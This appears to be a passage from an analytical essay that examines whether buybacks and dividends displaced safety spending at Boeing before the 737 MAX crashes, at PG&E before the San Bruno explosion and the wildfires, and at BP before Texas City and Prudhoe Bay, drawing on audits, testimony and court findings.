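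Lazonick and Sakinç have a stronger case with Boeing's earlier payouts. From 2004 to 2008 Boeing spent $11.0 billion on buybacks and $4.8 billion on dividends, and it had been studying a replacement for the 737 since 2005. If it had gone ahead then, it might have had a new aircraft to offer when Airbus launched the A320neo. But it would have had to develop that aircraft alongside the 787, which went badly wrong even without another new airliner competing for its engineers.

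A new aircraft would have avoided the design problem that the MAX inherited from the low-slung 737, but it is less clear that it would have been safer overall. For example, regulators grounded the newly certified 787 in January 2013 after two battery fires. The committee notes that investigators blamed flawed safety assumptions at Boeing and weak FAA oversight, much as the committee's staff later did for the MAX.

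The claim that buybacks displaced a new aircraft is more convincing for the years after 2013. By the mid-2010s Boeing had no modern aircraft for about 250 passengers on medium-length routes. Fortune reports that it spent an average of $2.47 billion a year on commercial aircraft research and $6.2 billion on buybacks. An analyst named Hamilton told the magazine that returning only half of the free cash flow to shareholders "could have funded an entire airplane program". Half of Boeing's payouts from 2016 to 2018 was about $18 billion, so he may be right. But that aircraft would have served a different market from the MAX, and its absence did not cause the crashes.

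### One sensor and no simulator

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. Because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing had to mount the engines further forward and higher on the wings, which in some conditions made the nose more likely to rise. If the nose rises too far, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls.

Boeing dealt with this through software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The MAX had two such sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down even in normal flight, and it could do so again after the pilots had pulled up. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the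 Ethiopian one.

The aircraft already had a second sensor, so saving money on parts doesn't explain why MCAS used only one. During a simulator test in November 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance is based on pilots reacting within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots. In 2015 a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

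The committee's documents point to a different financial motive, which was to spare airlines the cost of simulator training. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the previous 737 to qualify for the MAX with a short computer course, so that they could switch easily between the two aircraft. In December 2011 Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer, that committed it to cutting the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 on firm order and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose at least $200 million, or nearly $400 million if Southwest exercised every option.

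This goal affected how Boeing described MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to present it as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Within hours, the company asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

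The goal also affected what Boeing put in the aircraft. Some engineers wanted to add synthetic airspeed, a computed speed estimate that pilots can use when the normal instruments fail. The 787 already had it, and it might have helped the Lion Air crew recognize that a sensor was faulty. According to an engineer's internal complaint, managers rejected the idea three times because of its cost and its possible effect on training. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved a computer course that it expected to take about two hours.

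### Was Boeing short of money?

Boeing cut costs during the development of the MAX. An internal presentation from July 2012 shows that the company had cut 2,000 working hours from regression testing of the aircraft's electronics, which checks that changes have not broken working features. It was also considering cutting 3,000 hours from flight-test support and 8,000 from engineering simulator work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure lists these as examples of how cost and schedule pressure undermined safety, though it doesn't say that keeping those hours would have exposed the fault in MCAS.

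The savings from these cuts were tiny compared with Boeing's payouts. At a guessed rate of $200 an hour, all 13,000 hours would have cost $2.6 million, about what Boeing spent on buybacks every three hours in 2017. The timing also doesn't fit well with buybacks as the motive, since Boeing made the cuts six months before it resumed repurchasing shares. Boeing was paying a dividend in 2012, but it didn't need to cut test hours to afford it.

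The Southwest discount was a much bigger sum, but even the full $391 million would have been only about 4% of the 2017 buybacks. Boeing stood to lose more than the discount, because requiring simulator training would have made the MAX less attractive to other airlines too. In 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned that a training requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, who had no simulators. By 2018 orders and deliveries together had passed 5,000 aircraft. Boeing would have had the same reason to protect those sales even if it had paid nothing to shareholders.

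The schedule mattered too. Managers installed clocks in the conference room where they held their reviews, counting down to the first flight and another milestone. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told the committee that "the value of a day" was one of the programme's mantras. After the first flight in January 2016, Boeing gave the chief project engineer company stock to thank him for his work. A larger budget could have paid for more testing, but the programme would still have had to accept a delay if the tests found a problem.

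Boeing's handling of a cockpit alert on the MAX closely fits the definition of deferred safety spending. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing reported to its supplier that the alert didn't work on most of the fleet. It then decided to wait until 2020 to correct the software, when it planned to introduce a new version of the aircraft. It did not tell airlines until after the Lion Air crash, by which time it had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The FAA later said that its safety rules didn't require the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work because it was part of the approved design. Boeing bought back $9.2 billion of shares in 2017, so it could have afforded the correction, but the buybacks also seem unlikely to be why it postponed a software update.

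In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and late parts were making the aircraft unsafe. When they met in July, Pierson said the military would halt production in such circumstances. He testified that the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production. Slowing the factory would have been expensive, but Boeing could have afforded a pause. In the second quarter of 2018 alone, Boeing (2018) reported $3.0 billion of buybacks, about as much as it made from four months of MAX production at the peak rate. However, the known fault behind the crashes was in the design, and a pause in assembly would not have corrected it.

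The committee quotes Lazonick's view that payouts may have been a key reason Boeing spent too little on testing and safety analysis, but it doesn't adopt this as a finding. It mainly blames competition with Airbus, mistaken assumptions, concealment and weak oversight. Some former employees told its staff that Boeing had changed after its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, and that financial decisions had gradually replaced engineering ones. Their accounts are hard to test, but they suggest a more plausible link than Boeing directly moving money from testing to buybacks. Managers whose main concern is the share price may approve large buybacks and also resist anything that would delay an aircraft or make it harder to sell.

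Executive pay could have encouraged both. Muilenburg received $95.9 million from 2015 to 2018, according to Lazonick and Sakinç. About half came from shares and options, and another third from bonuses tied at first to Boeing's profits. From 2014, a large part of senior executives' long-term pay also depended on how Boeing's shares performed against those of 24 other companies. These incentives show a motive, but they don't show that any executive rejected a safety measure because of it.

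In May 2025 Boeing reached an agreement with the US Justice Department to end a criminal case over what it had told the FAA about MCAS. The department had concluded a year earlier, a few months after a panel called a door plug blew out of a MAX in flight, that Boeing had broken a previous settlement. The new agreement required Boeing to accept a fine of $487.2 million, half of which it had already paid, provide $444.5 million for the families of those who died, and spend $455 million on its safety, quality and compliance programmes. In 2017 Boeing spent $455 million on its own shares every 18 days, on average. The two sides negotiated the $455 million for safety programmes years after the crashes, so it doesn't measure what proper safety work on the MAX would have cost. But it is more than the most Boeing would have owed Southwest, on the aircraft the airline had ordered or reserved, if pilots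 had needed simulator training.

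## PG&E's dividends, gas pipelines and uncut trees

An outsider judging whether a regulated utility spent enough on safety can at least start from an official figure, whereas nobody can say exactly what Boeing should have spent on the safety of the 737 MAX. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides what PG&E may charge its customers. Every few years PG&E forecasts the cost of running and maintaining its network, and customer groups challenge the forecast. The CPUC then sets rates to cover the costs it accepts, known as PG&E's authorised spending, plus a return for shareholders.

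Customers then pay those rates whether or not PG&E does the work. If the CPUC authorises $80 million of maintenance for a year and PG&E spends $70 million, the other $10 million becomes extra profit before tax. CPUC staff said in January 2012 that the commission generally couldn't ask for such money back, according to newspaper stories reproduced in an email exchange between PG&E and the regulator (Clanon, 2012, *Newswire, SFC, MN*). PG&E could also move money from one job to another, but the CPUC's *Opening Brief of the Consumer Protection and Safety Division* (2013) cites a 2004 warning from the commission that this did not allow PG&E to put off maintenance it had said it would do.

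Spending less than the authorised amount is a much more direct sign of deferred safety spending than a large payout, but it isn't proof, since the company may have made real savings or asked for too much.

### The audit of the gas business

On 9 September 2010 a large PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. Federal investigators blamed a badly welded section that PG&E had installed in 1956 and an inspection programme that failed to find it. The CPUC's safety staff commissioned Overland Consulting, a firm that specialises in utility regulation, to compare authorised and actual spending in PG&E's gas transmission and storage business from 1997 to 2010.

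PG&E reports its actual spending to federal regulators, but its authorised spending was much harder to establish. In every year except 2004, the CPUC had approved a settlement between PG&E and other parties, and most of these settlements fixed what customers would pay without specifying how much was for maintenance or investment. Overland had to estimate the missing amounts, mainly from forecasts PG&E had filed when applying for new rates.

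The audit, dated December 2011, found that PG&E had spent $39.2 million less than authorised on running costs and $95.4 million less on investment. Gary Harpster, who managed it, accepted several corrections from PG&E's expert, which made the total shortfall bigger. These are the revised differences between actual and authorised spending, added up from the yearly figures in Harpster (2012), *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster*:

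| Period | Running costs ($m) | Investment ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | −4.6 | −21.9 | −26.5 |
| 2003 | −10.8 | −10.9 | −21.6 |
| 2004 | −8.0 | −60.9 | −68.9 |
| 2005–2007 | −7.0 | +29.1 | +22.2 |
| 2008–2010 | −9.5 | −52.1 | −61.7 |
| 1997–2010 | −39.9 | −116.7 | −156.6 |

The total is 5.7% of authorised spending, and 2004 alone accounts for more than 40% of the total. The investment shortfall for 1997–2002 was small because PG&E invested $80 million more than authorised in the last two years, after investing $102 million less than authorised over the first four. The later money didn't necessarily pay for the work PG&E had skipped, because the company was also expanding the system's capacity at the time.

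Overland also found that the gas business was very profitable. From 1999 to 2010 it earned an average return of 14.3% a year on shareholders' investment, compared with the roughly 11.2% the CPUC had authorised. By Harpster's revised figures, the business had $435 million more than it needed to earn the authorised return, of which $244 million was revenue above the authorised level. If these figures are right, the other $191 million came from costs that were lower than the CPUC had allowed for, including taxes and financing as well as maintenance. The original audit put the total at $430 million and the revenue portion at $224 million, but the San Francisco Chronicle wrongly described the whole $430 million as revenue above the authorised level.

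### PG&E's reply

When the audit came out, PG&E declined to discuss the details, though its president, Chris Johns, admitted that the company's past gas practices "were not what they should have been". PG&E later hired its own expert, Matthew O'Loughlin, who concluded that the company had spent $43 million more than authorised on running costs and $262 million more on investment. Brattle, the consulting firm behind his analysis, still summarises it that way in *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures* and calls Overland's audit deficient.

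Both sides used almost the same figures for actual spending, so the dispute was about what the CPUC had authorised. Most of the gap comes from investment in 2008–2010, when PG&E spent $610 million. Overland estimated the authorised amount at $662 million, using PG&E's forecasts. O'Loughlin inferred $335 million from the total revenue in the settlement. PG&E's own method, based on its budgets, gave $616 million.

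O'Loughlin's estimate is hard to believe. If he was right, PG&E overspent by 82% for three years, yet the company told Harpster it knew of no internal documents showing such overspending. About half of the overspending he found on running costs was also money PG&E spent responding to the explosion. Overland's estimate is questionable too, because it treats a forecast that PG&E filed before a settlement as the amount the CPUC approved afterwards, and parties to a settlement often agree on less than the company asked for.

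Mark Wetzell, the administrative law judge who heard the case for the CPUC, didn't accept either method. In Wetzell (2014), *Presiding Officer's Decision*, he declined to find that PG&E had overspent or underspent its authorised amounts in thirteen of the fourteen years. The exception was 2004, when the CPUC had set explicit figures and both experts agreed on a shortfall of about $70 million. He noted that even this figure covered more than safety, because PG&E's accounts didn't separate running costs for safety from other running costs.

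### What the gas managers wrote

Wetzell nevertheless found that PG&E broke state law from January 2008 until the explosion by cutting its gas safety budgets too far. He reasoned that a company could spend the full authorised amount and still not spend enough to keep its pipes safe. His evidence came from PG&E's own planning papers, which the company's expert had not tried to rebut.

The papers describe PG&E putting off safety spending. In late 2007 the gas business warned that "long-term reliable operation is jeopardized at the current level of funding". Management then approved 47% less for maintenance projects than the business had requested. In 2009 the gas business said the cuts left it unable to fund all of its top-priority repairs, which PG&E defined as high-risk work. That October, vice presidents asked how it could get by in 2010 on $89.8 million, after it had originally projected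 needing $111.1 million. PG&E also adopted an initiative to postpone all pipeline projects not required by regulations or contracts until 2011 or later.

PG&E saved money on inspections too. Its most thorough method was to send a device called a smart pig through the pipe to look for flaws. A cheaper method, done mostly from above ground, was mainly useful for finding corrosion. PG&E's engineers wrote in 2008 that they would strongly prefer smart pigs for the higher-stress pipelines, but that this was "not financially viable at current funding rates". The company inspected an average of 125 miles of pipe a year from the inside between 2005 and 2008, but an average of 26 miles a year in 2009 and 2010.

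The papers are less clear about who benefited from the cuts. The CPUC's safety staff noted that over the same years PG&E had paid regular dividends and spent $2.3 billion buying back stock, about fifteen times the total shortfall Overland found. The buybacks show that PG&E could have paid for the missing work. But Overland could not trace the gas surplus, and concluded only that PG&E had used it for "general corporate purposes".

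O'Loughlin testified in PG&E's defence that it sets each division's budget according to the priorities of the whole company, whatever that division earns, and that other parts of the company had done less well than gas. In 2010, for example, PG&E took money from every division, including gas transmission, for a reserve allocated to electricity distribution and nuclear power. Some of the gas money may therefore have gone to the electricity network rather than to shareholders. That would not excuse unsafe pipes, but it weakens the claim that payouts displaced the work.

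Other evidence points to managers' incentives. A PG&E planning document listed meeting shareholders' expectations among its aims, and the company's scorecard put earnings first. The scorecard's only safety measure was the employee injury rate, which would not reflect deteriorating pipelines. Michael Picker, then the CPUC's new president, told state senators that the utility had in some cases diverted money approved for safety to executive pay, as reported in the Los Angeles Times article *Funds for safety went to utility execs' pay instead, PUC president says* (2015).

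It is also uncertain whether the cuts caused the explosion. A consultant for PG&E testified that the cuts had not affected any planned inspection of the section that failed. CPUC staff answered that the plan itself was the problem, because PG&E had chosen an inspection method that couldn't find bad welds. Wetzell agreed that this choice broke federal rules. In 2008 and 2010, PG&E had considered preparing part of the same pipeline for smart pigs, but put the project off both times for lack of engineering resources. The project would have covered only about the first 33 miles, however, and the pipe broke at mile 39. PG&E might well have found the flaw if it had been willing to spend more on inspection, but it isn't clear that any one of the postponed jobs would have found it.

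In April 2015 the CPUC ordered PG&E to pay $1.6 billion over the explosion. PG&E had held its dividend level since 2010, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulators Order PG&E to Pay $1.6B for Deadly Gas Blast* (2015). By then Overland had also audited PG&E's smaller local gas pipes and again criticised the company for shortchanging safety. PG&E disputed some of those findings and said it had recently spent more on improvements than customers had paid for, KPBS (2013) reported.

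### Dividends and hazardous trees

More than 170 wildfires burned in northern California in October 2017, and state investigators blamed PG&E for 18 of them. In November 2018 the Camp Fire killed 85 people and destroyed nearly 14,000 homes in and around the town of Paradise. By then PG&E was on probation for crimes connected with the San Bruno explosion, and William Alsup, the federal judge overseeing it, began asking why the company's power lines kept starting fires.

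In a March 2019 order, Alsup cited PG&E's admission that in June 2017 it had still not dealt with 3,962 trees that it had identified in 2016 as liable to fall on its lines or otherwise damage them. Reorg (2019), a financial news service, quotes his conclusion that some of PG&E's dividends "could and should have been kept" and spent on complying with the law. Alsup later restricted the company's dividends until it complied.

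Alsup and the press have used several totals for those dividends, partly because the utility and its parent company, PG&E Corporation, both pay them. The utility paid $925 million in 2016 and $798 million in 2017, nearly all of it to the parent. The parent paid its own common shareholders $921 million and $1 billion in those years, which is the $1.9 billion that Claims Journal and others reported. Adding the utility's dividends to the parent's would count most of the money twice.

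The larger totals cover more years. At a hearing on 2 April 2019, Alsup said PG&E had "pumped out $4.5 billion in dividends and let the tree budget wither", according to the broadcaster KQED. Atkins (2019), *PG&E Must Trim Trees Before Paying Investors, Judge Says*, gives $4.1 billion for the same hearing. KQED corrected its story to say $4.5 billion, so Alsup more likely said that. Neither report states a period. PG&E later told the court that it had paid $5.1 billion from 2012 to 2017, Courthouse News reported. Subtracting the $1.9 billion for 2016 and 2017 leaves about $800 million a year for the four years before, so dividends from 2013 to 2017 would come to roughly $4.3 billion. Both figures from the hearing are probably rough totals for those five years. In July he wrote of "almost five billion dollars" in Alsup (2019), *Judge Alsup Request for Information from PG&E*, which is close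 to PG&E's six-year total.

PG&E (2019) replied that looking only at dividends was misleading. The company said it spends more cash than its operations bring in, so it has to raise money from investors, who expect a dividend in return. By its account, investors put in $6.5 billion from 2012 to 2017, which was $1.4 billion more than they received. By that measure PG&E's net payouts were negative, so an outsider looking for companies whose payouts were draining their cash would have missed it.

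The argument explains why a utility pays dividends, but not why PG&E left trees uncut. Investors mainly fund new equipment, on which the CPUC lets the company earn a return. Cutting back trees is a running cost that earns no such return, so a company can invest heavily in its network and still have a reason to hold down its tree budget. If investors were willing to put in $6.5 billion, PG&E would have had trouble claiming it lacked the money for a few thousand trees.

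### Money, workers or careless inspection?

Alsup's remark that PG&E let the tree budget wither could be tested by comparing authorised and actual spending on tree work for each year before the fires, as Overland did for gas. The argument in court was mostly about dividends, the number of trees and the supply of workers, so the firmest evidence for his finding is the admitted backlog. It shows that PG&E knew about dangerous trees and was late in dealing with them, but not that the budget had shrunk or that PG&E had spent less on tree work than customers had paid for.

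If each tree cost $5,000 to remove, which is a guess, clearing the backlog of 3,962 would have cost about $20 million, or 2% of what PG&E's parent company paid its shareholders in 2017. That is so small a share that the dividend seems unlikely to be why PG&E didn't remove them. Making the whole grid safe would have cost far more. Alsup had at first proposed that PG&E inspect and repair the entire grid before the next fire season, which the company said would cost $150 billion, nearly eighty times the dividends for 2016 and 2017.

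PG&E told Alsup that it couldn't hire enough qualified inspectors and tree workers. It has about 100,000 miles of overhead line, and tens of millions of trees could touch those lines. It added that a tree can pass an inspection and become dangerous the next day. Alsup disagreed, writing that trees take years to grow as high as a power line, so regular inspections should catch them, and that PG&E should train its own crews if it couldn't find enough contractors.

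Both could be right about different periods. In 2019 PG&E was trying to expand its tree work very quickly, and more money could not have produced thousands of trained workers in a few months. But a company that had paid for more crews each year would have had more of them when it needed them. Earlier savings can cause a shortage of workers, and without the yearly budgets it is difficult to tell how much they contributed to this one.

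Two years without dividends were not enough for PG&E to catch up on its tree work. The company suspended dividends in December 2017, two months after the first of these fires, and filed for bankruptcy in January 2019. In January 2020 it admitted that it was still not fully complying with the law on clearing trees, according to Alsup (2020), *Order to Show Cause*. SFBay's *Judge orders PG&E to keep all equipment records, hire tree inspection crew* reports that Alsup wrote in a later order that the company had made "only a small dent" in its backlog. This is only a rough test of whether dividends had been the main obstacle, because PG&E was bankrupt and had taken on much more work than before.

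Paying for more inspections of the same quality would have solved only part of the problem. A court-appointed monitor found that PG&E's contractors had missed some dangerous trees, including urgent cases. CPUC staff had also alleged in June 2019, after investigating the 2017 fires, that PG&E's tree-management procedures were deficient.

The Camp Fire, the deadliest of the fires, started when a worn hook broke on a transmission tower nearly 100 years old and a live line fell against the metal; trees played no part. Contractors had inspected the tower days earlier without reporting any hardware faults. Old equipment fits the theory of deferred spending well, and Alsup blamed the fires on years in which PG&E "cheated on maintenance of its grid" to enlarge dividends, bonuses and political contributions. The political contributions, at least, were too small to matter. PG&E put them at $5.3 million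 in total for 2017 and 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PG&E rebuts WSJ story that linked power line upgrade delays to Camp fire* (2019).

At another hearing, Alsup said that PG&E had neglected its maintenance budgets to pay more dividends and bonuses "even though they won't admit it", The Nation Thailand reported in *PG&E judge says bankrupt utility violated its probation terms*. The evidence he cited about the trees mostly supports a narrower conclusion, that PG&E had the money and didn't get the work done, though he had years of filings to draw on and may have been right about the company's priorities. The case is stronger for the gas pipelines because there are documents in which managers turn down specific requests for money, although Alsup's remarks about dividends are better known.

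### Spending since the fires

PG&E declared its next dividend on common shares in November 2023, almost six years after the suspension, at one cent a share. By then it was spending so much on preventing wildfires that its regulator, the CPUC, was asking whether customers should pay for all of it. The CPUC's *Decision Granting, in Part, Request by Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (February 2026) let PG&E collect $1.607 billion, mostly for wildfire prevention, tree work and storm and other emergency costs from 2022. PG&E had asked for about $2.1 billion, including $833 million for tree work. The CPUC refused $172.5 million of the tree costs, about a fifth.

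PG&E asked to recover these sums on top of its regular rates, so they understate its total spending on wildfire prevention. The incentives also differ, because PG&E spends the money first and then has to persuade the CPUC that a prudent manager would have done the same. It can't profit by collecting money for this work in advance and not doing it, but it risks losing money on work that the CPUC later judges excessive.

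Outsiders now have more information than Overland did about work that customers pay for in advance. After San Bruno, California passed a law requiring utilities to account for underspending, and PG&E now reports authorised and actual spending for each programme and explains some of the differences. But when the CPUC reviewed the report for 2019, the authorised figures were still "imputed regulatory values", so anyone comparing them with actual spending was relying on an estimate of what the regulator had approved.

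## BP's payouts and cost cuts before Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

The British oil company BP had three serious accidents in just over five years. An explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in March 2005. A year later, a corroded pipeline at Prudhoe Bay caused the largest oil spill to date on Alaska's North Slope. In April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and poured oil into the Gulf of Mexico for nearly three months. As at PG&E, investigators obtained internal papers about budgets, and at Texas City they traced the orders to cut costs to BP's chief executive.

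### What BP paid out

BP merged with the American oil company Amoco in 1998, bought another, ARCO, in 2000, and turned to buybacks once it had absorbed them. *BP to Buy Back Shares in Plan* (Long, 2004) reported that in March 2004 BP promised to spend all its excess cash flow on its own shares for three years, provided oil stayed above $20 a barrel. BP's *Annual Report and Accounts 2005* lists a similar target of returning to shareholders all free cash flow beyond what the company needed for investment and dividends.

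The figures below are in billions of dollars and come from BP's annual reports and results. Dividends and operating cash flow for 2001 to 2003 are derived from the share data in BP's *Financial and Operating Information 2001-2005* (2006).

| Year | Operating cash flow | Dividends | Buybacks | Payout share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 17.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 35% |
| 2002 | 15.9 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 38% |
| 2003 | 16.3 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 47% |
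| 2004 | 23.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 58% |
| 2005 | 26.7 | 7.4 | 11.6 | 71% |
| 2006 | 28.2 | 7.7 | 15.5 | 82% |
| 2007 | 24.7 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 63% |
| 2008 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 2.9 | 35% |
| 2009 | 27.7 | 10.5 | 0 | 38% |
| 2010 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 0 | 19% |

The table starts in 2001 because the earlier cash flow figures aren't comparable. BP's operating cash flow after tax, on an older, adjusted measure, was $8.7 billion in 1999 and $16.1 billion in 2000. BP paid a dividend of about 20 cents a share in both years, which cost roughly $4 billion in 1999.

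BP's payout share stayed below the levels Boeing maintained before the 737 MAX crashes. It peaked in 2006, the year after the Texas City explosion, and had fallen by more than half by 2009, the year before Deepwater Horizon.

BP also had a reasonable answer to the charge that it was underinvesting. In remarks BP published in 2006, its chief executive, John Browne, said the company had reinvested 65% of its operating cash flow from 2003 to 2005, against an average of 54% at its peers. Over the same three years it paid out about 61% to shareholders. The total exceeds 100% because BP also sold $22.5 billion of businesses and other assets. But a company can invest heavily in new oil fields while an old refinery deteriorates, and a company-wide investment rate would not show it.

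### Texas City and the 25% targets

On 23 March 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a unit that raises the octane of petrol. They overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid, which spilled into an old emergency drum and shot out of its open stack. Vapour from the liquid exploded, killing 15 people in or near work trailers and injuring 180.

The main official account of the Texas City explosion, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), is by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The board found that the refinery's decline began under Amoco, which owned it before merging with BP. Maintenance spending fell 41% between 1992 and 1999, and capital spending fell 84% between 1992 and 2000. BP's payouts can't explain the cuts Amoco made before the merger.

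BP then cut further. In 1999 its chief executive (Browne, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*) set a target of cutting the business units' cash costs by at least 25% from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of refining and marketing told refinery leaders to treat the target as a directive. One of them thought the cut was unsafe and refused to make it in full. Texas City cut its fixed costs by 23% in a single year, close to the full target. It reduced maintenance and inspection staff, training courses and fire drills, and cut capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance by 45%, or $33 million.

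In 2002 the Texas City refinery's new site director described its equipment as "in complete decline" and, after consulting London, ordered a study. The study found overdue inspections and more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years, warned of a major accident, and recommended spending another $235 million on maintenance. A second internal study linked the refinery's condition to a decade of lower maintenance spending. That October, shortly after the first study, BP's vice president for refining told the refineries that their finances were in "crisis mode". The manager of the part of the site where the explosion later happened responded with cuts that included stopping new training courses.

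BP's profit from refining and marketing fell by more than half in 2002, to $1.9 billion. The company still paid its shareholders $6 billion that year, about 26 times the extra maintenance money in the study. BP's strategy was to limit the capital it gave to refining because the business was volatile, so the Texas City refinery was competing for money with BP's oil fields as well as its shareholders.

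The next round of cuts is harder to excuse because, by late 2004, three workers had died at Texas City within the year and the refinery was heading for a record profit of more than $1 billion, the highest of any BP refinery. BP's refining executives still issued a "challenge" to cut budgets by 25% for 2005. Early plans applied the cut to capital spending, including money for safety and for keeping the plant in working order. The refinery's leader argued that the cut was too deep and got less than half of the money restored. In February 2005, a month before the refinery exploded, his managers asked for another $41 million in the 2006 budget.

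This case meets the conditions for proof of means unusually well. Managers had identified the work, and in a 2003 review they recorded that most of the resulting tasks hadn't been done "because of budget constraints". BP spent $7.5 billion buying back its own shares in 2004, so it had money for the work even if the refinery's budget didn't cover it. As at Boeing, the promise to give shareholders all spare cash also made payouts compete with safety spending.

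However, the executives gave other reasons for the pressure on Texas City. They told the refinery that its profit didn't justify the capital it used. A review found that it earned 10% of BP's refining profits but took 18% of refining's capital spending on environmental and safety compliance. An industry comparison also showed that it spent more on maintenance than similar refineries, and in 2004 its managers adopted a goal of closing that 25% gap. The comparison may have misled them, because a refinery with a large maintenance backlog can spend more than its competitors and still be in worse condition. Texas City's maintenance spending had risen by a third in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns.

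The refinery's bonus scheme also gave cost-related measures a weight of 50% and safety 10%. The only safety measure was the rate of personal injuries and, as with PG&E's scorecard, a falling injury rate was weak evidence of the equipment's condition. BP's refining leadership raised the site's bonus scores after people died there in 2004.

### How much did the cuts contribute?

Several of the cost cuts affected the unit that exploded. In *Testimony of Carolyn W. Merritt* (Merritt, 2007), the safety board's chair told Congress that BP had cut training posts by nearly 75%. In 1999 it had also removed one of the two control-room operators who monitored the unit and a neighbouring one, and in 2001 it gave the remaining operator a third unit. Cost had discouraged managers from replacing the emergency drum with a flare, which burns off escaping gas. Merritt said a flare would have prevented the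 explosion or made it much less severe. Managers also knew before the restart that three instruments and valves on the tower were faulty, but didn't have them repaired.

Other causes had little to do with the budget. BP had put the trailers too close to the unit and didn't clear people out of them for the restart. Its leaders also focused far more on slips, falls and car accidents than on the risk of an explosion.

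BP disputed the emphasis on money. A spokesman pointed out that the company's own investigators had not named budget decisions as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB*. The other independent review, by the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), was also more cautious than the safety board. The panel, usually called the Baker panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, examined all five of BP's American refineries. It found that BP had not always provided the resources needed to prevent major accidents, but the panel did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever intentionally withheld funding from safety work to save money.

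The two findings are compatible. Under its terms of reference, the Baker panel was not to assign blame or duplicate the safety board's search for causes. An executive can also order a 25% cut across every refinery without deciding to withhold money from any particular repair. That may be the most worrying feature of such targets, because whoever sets them need not know what the refineries will give up to meet them.

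### Corrosion at Prudhoe Bay

In March 2006 BP discovered that about 5,000 barrels of oil had leaked from a pipeline in the western half of the Prudhoe Bay field. A much smaller leak in the eastern half followed in August, and BP began shutting down the field, which produced about 8% of American oil. Both leaks were in the oil transit lines, 16 miles of large pipe that carried processed oil towards the Trans-Alaska Pipeline.

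Operators inspect such lines with smart pigs and use simpler maintenance pigs to clear out water and sediment. BP had not sent a smart pig through the western line since 1998. The Washington Times (2006) reported that Steve Marshall, who ran BP's Alaskan business, admitted to Congress that more consistent pigging could have limited the corrosion. According to Horsley (2006), the head of the federal pipeline regulator said BP's standard of care was "well below" what he usually saw from other operators of such lines.

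BP's main defence was that it had been spending more. The chairman of BP America told the Senate that the corrosion budget for Alaska was $74 million in 2006, up 80% since 2001, although the field was producing less oil (Malone, *Written Testimony*, 2006). He also said BP had found signs of corrosion nearby in 2005 and scheduled a smart-pig inspection for mid-2006, but the line leaked first.

A growing budget can still be too small for an ageing field. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm BP hired to investigate, reported in 2007 that the Alaskan business had been under "severe budget pressure". Managers worked to targets set from above and rarely exceeded them, and the business had deferred some projects meant to keep the pipes sound. Merritt saw striking similarities between these findings and her agency's work on Texas City. In both places, budgets depended on what managers thought they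 could afford, with too little analysis of the risks.

Internal emails seemed to give even clearer evidence. *Statement of Congressman John D. Dingell, Chairman* (2007) quoted one showing that BP staff had stopped injecting a corrosion-slowing chemical "due to budgetary constraints". Another showed that they knew corrosion might increase as a result. This is a plain case of deferred safety spending, but the chemical was for waste-water pipes, so the decision didn't cause the leaks. Dingell said other emails mentioned halting smart-pig runs and other inspections, in many cases apparently to save money.

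Booz Allen's consultants doubted that money alone would have prevented the leaks. According to Loy (2007), in *Savings undercut pipeline upkeep*, they found that the corrosion team had made trade-offs to meet its budget but was also overconfident. The transit lines had not failed in 29 years, and the team thought they were safe because water had already been removed from the oil. As production fell, the oil moved more slowly and carried more water and sediment, but nobody reassessed the risk. Malone told Congress that because the team trusted its existing methods, it wouldn't necessarily have used extra money, according to Snow (2007), in *US House cites similar problems with BP pipeline, refinery*.

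BP paid for the Booz Allen study, and the finding that larger budgets wouldn't have helped suited the company. But the study's explanation fits the evidence. BP didn't regard these lines as a serious risk until shortly before the first leak, and federal rules at the time exempted low-pressure lines like them, so the missed pigging hardly counts as deferred safety spending. Still, cost cutting could have contributed to BP's ignorance of the risk. BP's auditors had told the business in 2004 to revise its corrosion strategy, but it hadn't.

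Once BP understood the problem, it had no trouble paying to fix it. It planned to spend more than $150 million replacing the 16 miles of pipe, less than 1% of its payouts to shareholders in 2005. It also planned to spend $195 million on major maintenance at Prudhoe Bay in 2007, nearly four times the 2004 level.

### Deepwater Horizon and the price of a day

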